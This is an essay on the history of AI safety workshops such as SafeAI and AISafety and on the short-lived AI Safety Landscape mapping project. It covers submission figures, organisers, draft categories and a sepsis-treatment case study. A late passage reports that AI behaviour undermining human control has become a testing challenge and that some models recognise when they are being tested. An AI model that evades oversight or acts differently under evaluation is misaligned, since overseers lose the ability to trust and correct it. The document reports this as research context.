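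An engineer might see this as an extreme version of the recertification problem that OPENCOSS and AMASS worked on. Each change here also alters whoever makes the next one, whereas changing a brake controller doesn't alter the people who work on it.

But the organisers put these papers in different sessions, so no discussant had to review them together. The two fields mixed more closely in the session on assurance, where Ashmore and Banks shared a debate with Gavin Leech, Nandi Schoots and Joar Skalse, who had studied the safety properties of systems that learn logical rules, and with a group that had built a way for automated cars to assess their own competence.

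The reviewers were the most mixed group. Espinoza and colleagues thank 55 committee members, including themselves, for reviewing 44 submissions. The list included Russell, Yampolskiy and Krakovna, as well as people from Renault, NVIDIA, the car-parts maker DENSO and an Airbus subsidiary. At least two members read each paper, and they knew who had written it. That makes it easier to favour well-known authors, which may matter more in a small community where reviewers and authors know each other.

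### Did interest decline?

SafeAI grew over most of the years for which there are records. It received 33 submissions in 2019 and 48 in 2023, when it took two days instead of one. The 2020 figures come from Bang, Barash and colleagues (2020), in *The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence 2020 Workshop Program*, and the 2023 figures from Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)*.

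| Workshop | Submissions | Full papers | Talks, short papers and posters | All accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAI 2019 | 33 | 12 (36%) | 10 | 22 (67%) |
| SafeAI 2020 | 45 | 13 (29%) | 17 | 30 (67%) |
| SafeAI 2021 | 44 | 13 (30%) | 12 | 25 (57%) |
| SafeAI 2023 | 48 | 17 (35%) | 11 | 28 (58%) |
| AISafety 2019 | – | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| AISafety 2024 | 11 | 8 (73%) | 0 | 8 (73%) |

(For SafeAI 2019, Barash and colleagues give an acceptance rate of 39%, but 12 papers out of 33 is 36%.)

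AISafety received fewer submissions in 2024 than in 2019. The organisers accepted 20 contributions in 2019, so they must have received at least that many, but in 2024 they received 11. They accepted almost three quarters of those, so the workshop shrank because fewer papers came in, not because selection became stricter. The drop from 48 submissions to 11 in the last two years of the table doesn't measure this decline, because the 48 went to SafeAI, which belonged to a different conference.

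The likely explanation is that researchers had more meetings to choose from. By 2025, the workshops at AAAI included one on datasets and evaluators of AI safety and another on preparing for superintelligence, according to AAAI. A researcher with a new result about language models could choose a meeting devoted to that subject, and engineers still had WAISE. Distance is a poor explanation, because the 2019 workshop was in Macao, which is just as far from Europe and America as the Korean island of Jeju, where the 2024 workshop was held. Researchers had not lost interest in AI safety either, as the field attracted far more of them in 2024 than in 2019.

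The reviewers' names support this explanation but don't prove it. Russell, Yampolskiy and Krakovna all reviewed for SafeAI in 2021, but none was among the 41 reviewers Pedroza and colleagues thanked in 2024. The eight papers from 2024 covered subjects such as noisy labels, private computation and detecting machine-written text. None was about AGI or value alignment, which had filled much of the programme in Macao. The AAAI workshop stayed broad for longer. In 2023, Russell discussed AGI there with Song-Chun Zhu, who heads an AGI institute in Beijing, and a Siemens engineer spoke about driverless regional trains.

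### Espinoza's part after 2021

Espinoza was listed first among the organisers of all six SafeAI and AISafety workshops from 2019 to 2021. He had already left CEA LIST for the European funder ECSEL JU when the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2021* (Espinoza, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) appeared in August 2021. Gabriel Pedroza of CEA LIST joined as its last-named editor.

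Pedroza led both series from 2022, and Espinoza dropped to fifth in the list of names, as in Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2022), *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022 (SafeAI 2022)*. In 2023 Espinoza was not an editor of SafeAI, though he was listed first among its reviewers. He remained an organiser of AISafety, listed seventh of fourteen in 2023 and fifth of ten in 2024. The order of names is only rough evidence of who did the work, but the timing fits with Espinoza handing the lead to Pedroza after taking a new job and staying on to help.

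IJCAI's list of workshops for its 2025 meeting in Montreal does not include AISafety (IJCAI, 2025). Han Yu, who had helped to organise the first AISafety, ran a workshop there on generative AI trained across many separate computers. SafeAI's fate is less clear. A workshop called Safe AI took place in 2025 with UAI, a conference on reasoning under uncertainty, and covered many of the same topics, but its *Call for papers* (2025) does not connect it with the AAAI series.

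### Did people end up working together?

Some people crossed from one community to the other. Ashmore had a paper at the first WAISE, among safety engineers, then published at SafeAI in 2019 and 2021 and also reviewed for it. Nathalie Baracaldo, one of the IBM team behind the backdoor paper, reviewed for the workshops in 2021, 2023 and 2024, judging work by engineers as well as by her own colleagues. Roel Dobbe, an advocate of system safety, joined the reviewers in 2023.

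Joint papers by safety engineers and machine-learning researchers are harder to find. Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote a survey of safety-relevant characteristics of AI for the first SafeAI, and with John Burden they presented experiments on side effects at the third. But Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh both came from the AI side and were already working together before the first workshop. In 2023, Pedroza presented a method for assessing trustworthiness with Juliette Mattioli of Thales, Souhaiel Khalfaoui of the car-parts maker Valeo and five others. This collaboration between research and industry probably owes more to Confiance.ai than to the workshops. Confiance.ai is a French programme on trustworthy AI, which Khalfaoui helped to present at the same workshop.

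Apart from the AI Safety Landscape, the clearest joint product was another workshop. In 2023, AISafety merged for a year with a meeting on safe reinforcement learning, the study of how systems can learn by trial and error without causing harm as they learn. *The IJCAI-23 Joint Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Pedroza, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which summarises the merged workshop, has fourteen authors. The following year AISafety kept reinforcement learning as a special focus, but the four organisers who had joined for the merger were no longer listed.

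## What did the AI Safety Landscape try to map, and what came of it?

The AI Safety Landscape was the workshop organisers' attempt to agree on what the field of AI safety covers. Engineers and machine-learning researchers could debate each other, but they often used different names for the same problem, or one name for different problems. The field also had no accepted list of subfields, so it was hard to tell which problems nobody was working on.

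Safety engineers, for example, use "assurance" for all the work of justifying trust in a system, and might expect a talk on it to cover safety cases. Researchers at DeepMind used the word for one of three parts of AI safety, alongside specification (saying what the system should do) and robustness (making it withstand unexpected conditions). According to the Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019), a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR used the same three headings, and its assurance talks included two on interpretability, the study of how to make a model's workings understandable.

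Different terms could also cover overlapping ideas. In *Safety of Artificial Intelligence*, McDermid and Jia (2020) noted that "distributional shift" overlaps with what engineers at York called robustness, and gave a flooded road as an example. They thought the two communities had little influence on each other partly because they lacked common terms. Both held regular events on AI safety, they wrote, but attendance was so skewed that these "don't really act as a meeting of minds". McDermid was helping to organise two series of such events at the time.

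Espinoza had worked on a version of this problem in OPENCOSS, which compared the standards of industries that had developed separate vocabularies. The Landscape's organisers planned a series of workshop reports describing the subfields of AI safety and the needs, practices and gaps in each. They hoped these would grow into a body of knowledge, an agreed account of what practitioners should know. It would include only generally accepted knowledge that applied to most AI safety problems, a difficult standard to meet because the field had so few settled methods.

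### From Macao to New York

The organisers of AISafety 2019 in Macao set aside the workshop's second day, 12 August, to begin the work. IJCAI's *AISafety 2019* (2019) announced invited talks on each "dimension" of the field, followed by panels, and asked for position papers of two to four pages. McDermid was due to speak, according to the University of York's *AI Safety 2019* (2019). The organisers wanted a first agreement on the field's scope and a simple set of top-level categories.

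In the call for their next workshop, AAAI's *SafeAI 2020* (2019), the organisers wrote that "we started" the initiative, so the credit belongs to the group. Espinoza's name comes first of eight on the Landscape's slides, and the SafeAI programme lists him as chair of the Landscape session in New York on 7 February 2020. He probably coordinated the work, but we can't tell from this who devised the categories.

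The day before that session, the group met at Bloomberg's offices in New York to decide what it was making. According to the slides by Espinoza and colleagues, participants favoured an online, interactive knowledge base, though it was unclear whether this would be a wiki. It was intended for researchers, engineers in industry, regulators and policymakers, as well as journalists and the general public. Each kind of user would start at a different point. For instance, a regulator who had to approve a self-braking car might start with questions about evidence, while a researcher might start with the unsolved problems of pedestrian detection. The group still had to work out what each kind of user would gain.

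It also aimed to map the communities' terms onto each other, which would let each community keep its own vocabulary. Participants discussed running the knowledge base with a working group, moderators and incentives for people to keep contributing.

At SafeAI the next day, the chairs gave a ten-minute update and Espinoza's session covered two papers. One proposed a field of "AI forensics" for investigating AI failures. The other, by Burden and Hernández-Orallo, related safety to how capable, general and controllable a system is.

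### The categories

The comments from New York show that the first draft included categories for foundations, runtime monitoring and process. It probably also had one for interaction between people and machines, since someone asked about adding interaction between machines.

| Category | What it covers | Change discussed in New York |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | Basic concepts and theory | Separate the theory from context and risk assessment |
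| Runtime monitoring | Watching a system in use and acting when something goes wrong | Put it under a wider category for architecture |
| Process | How a team develops and checks a system | Include systems engineering practices |
| Interaction | How a system affects those it works with | Add interaction between machines |
| Ethics | Which harms and trade-offs are acceptable | Possibly give it a category of its own |
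| Design and implementation | How engineers plan and build a system | Possibly add it |
| Policy and governance | Who sets the rules and enforces them | Add it |

For the self-braking car, foundations would include defining what counts as a hazard in a system that learns. Runtime monitoring would include detecting when the pedestrian detector is too uncertain, and process would include who reviewed the training data.

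Policy and governance was the most serious omission, because regulators were among the intended users. The proposal on runtime monitoring also made sense, since monitors and second sensors are both ways to arrange a safe system and so fit under architecture. A third proposal was to widen the top-level category from safety to include other properties that make a system trustworthy, which would have made the map more complete but harder to finish.

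Participants also raised the more basic question of whether they could build on existing classifications or had to start again. They discussed how anyone could approve a system with dangers that nobody has foreseen, and whether risk assessment should study machine behaviour in its own right. They wanted a large role for the social sciences, including psychology and economics. The organisers agreed to draft a second version that would list the contents of each category.

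### Did AGI belong on the map?

The case for including AGI was that some of its safety problems, such as value alignment and explainability, already have counterparts in present systems, so leaving it out would separate research that belongs together. The case against was that AGI was still hypothetical. Some of its problems would not appear in practice until much more powerful systems existed, so mapping them might be of little use to engineers and regulators in the near term.

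The organisers came to this question with different interests. CSER's *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks* describes a project led by Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh to chart the risks of AGI under different approaches to building it. McDermid and Jia called AGI "a distant prospect", though they saw some use in the research on it. That research uses causal influence diagrams, which show how an agent's decisions and goals depend on other things. The diagrams resemble models that safety engineers use, and McDermid and Jia thought this similarity might help connect the two communities.

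Hernández-Orallo (2020) also wrote a two-page paper on the Landscape for a conference on dependable computing. Its subtitle is "From short-term specific system engineering to long-term artificial general intelligence", so the Landscape still included AGI in the summer of 2020.

By late 2026, the case for leaving it out looked much weaker. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that AI behaviour that undermines human control is now a major practical challenge in safety testing. Some models can now recognise when they are being tested. Developers also increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, even in safety evaluations, so people may struggle to check the overseers. In 2020 these were mostly topics for AGI researchers, but engineers and regulators now have to deal with them, whether or not anyone calls today's systems AGI.

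Some problems did have to wait for more powerful systems, as the sceptics in New York had said, but only for about six years, and a body of knowledge should last longer than that. McDermid and Jia themselves complained that safety standards often lag well behind technology. If work on standards starts only after a problem appears in products, they will be late again.

### What became of the plan

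At the end of the New York meeting, people from more than a dozen organisations offered to help. The organisers expected the main contributors to include York, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and DEEL, a French-Canadian project on dependable AI. They meant to publish a specification within a couple of months that would settle the Landscape's form, governance and revised categories, and how to sustain it. They then planned to meet again at IJCAI in Yokohama in July.

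The pandemic prevented that. IJCAI postponed its conference to January 2021 and held it online, which was a particular problem for the Landscape because its organisers had planned to do most of the work face to face. IJCAI's *AISafety 2020* (2020) had still invited position papers on the Landscape, but dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2020* (2020) lists only one paper in that session, the one by McDermid and Jia.

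That paper does on a small scale what the Landscape was meant to do for the whole field. It divides the work into three layers, which McDermid and Jia compare to a sandwich. At the top, safety engineers identify hazards and turn them into requirements. In the middle, machine-learning developers train a model to meet those requirements. At the bottom, software engineers look for ordinary errors in the code, such as division by zero. Evidence from the lower layers goes into the safety case at the top.

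McDermid and Jia tried this on an experimental system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The system had learned from hospital records how much fluid to give patients and what dose of drugs to use to raise their blood pressure. A sudden large change in the dose of those drugs can cause dangerous blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. Doctors had made such a change for 2.6% of patients, while the system recommended one for 35%.

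The sudden changes arose because the system's description of a patient did not include the change from the previous dose, so it could not distinguish a sudden jump from a small adjustment. A machine-learning researcher would call this a mis-specified feature space, and a safety engineer would call it the cause of a hazard. McDermid and Jia describe how adding the change in dose, and penalising large changes during training, reduced the share of patients with a sudden change to 7.87%, which is still three times the doctors' rate. Because the comparison used past records, it shows that the recommendations became steadier but not that more patients would survive.

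The fields disagreed about acceptable failure rates as well as terminology. Safety standards may require no more than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours of operation, while machine-learning developers often accept errors in a few percent of cases. Since the safety limit applies to the whole system, engineers can close some of that gap with backups. But McDermid and Jia write that more work is needed to show how such systems can meet the targets.

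After that, the Landscape disappears from the workshops' documents. IJCAI's *AISafety 2021* (2021) no longer invited papers on it, and the organisers did not mention it in their prefaces to SafeAI 2021 or AISafety 2024. The specification document and the knowledge base seem never to have been published under the Landscape's name.

The New York plan may have had a successor in the *Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS)* (2021), which has an entry in a directory of consortia. The consortium planned an online, interactive knowledge base, built by consensus, that would cover the terminology, technologies, research gaps and people working in each subarea of AI safety. The two plans are so similar that the consortium was probably a continuation of the first, but the entry contains no names and describes only what the consortium intended to build.

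Lack of money probably mattered as much as the pandemic. OPENCOSS had a budget and written standards to compare, while the Landscape depended on volunteers and had to map a field whose contents were disputed. Espinoza had also moved to ECSEL JU by the time of the 2021 call, and nobody else seems to have taken over the project.

### How other maps fared

The organisers had wanted to coordinate with existing maps, including the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Research Landscape*, an interactive chart of research topics and how they connect. It draws on published research agendas, so it is more useful to a researcher looking for a problem than to an engineer with a product to approve.

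York's body of knowledge was closer to what engineers needed. It came from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, directed by McDermid, which worked on autonomous systems that use machine learning. The programme's researchers organised their guidance in the order engineers do the work, from preparing the data to training the model and then verifying it. For each stage they listed the properties that developers should aim for, and they based a method for assembling an assurance argument on these stages. The Landscape's categories were mostly topics, which help a newcomer survey a field but don't give an engineer a sequence to follow. The programme also funded York's research, including the sepsis paper.

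*AI safety solutions mapping* describes GRASP, a later project in Dubai that matches AI risks to the tools and methods developed to address them. GRASP is narrower than the Landscape, and its likely users are easier to identify.

The Singapore Consensus comes closest to the agreed map that the Landscape's organisers wanted. The 2026 edition has four areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling them in use, and preparing society for failures that still occur. The fourth became a separate area in this edition because harmful incidents had continued to increase despite efforts to prevent them. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. The document began as a draft based on the previous edition and existing reports, which went to the steering committee and all participants and was revised over several rounds. The Landscape's organisers had instead hoped to reach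 agreement in meetings.

The Singapore writers also had less to agree on, because their document excludes research on AI policy and narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Six years earlier, in 2020, the New York group had doubted whether general systems belonged on its map. The Singapore glossary defines assurance, verification and other terms only for use in the document, and the writers note that others define them differently. They agreed on a list of priorities without a shared vocabulary, but the field's boundaries are still unsettled. *What Is AI Safety?* found in 2025 that researchers had reached no consensus on which topics count as AI safety.

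Two of the Landscape's organisers, Mallah and Ó hÉigeartaigh, contributed to the first edition of *The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), and may have brought ideas from the earlier project with them. But *The Singapore Consensus* does not list the Landscape among its source frameworks, and what the two maps have in common, such as the monitoring of systems in use, was already standard in safety engineering.
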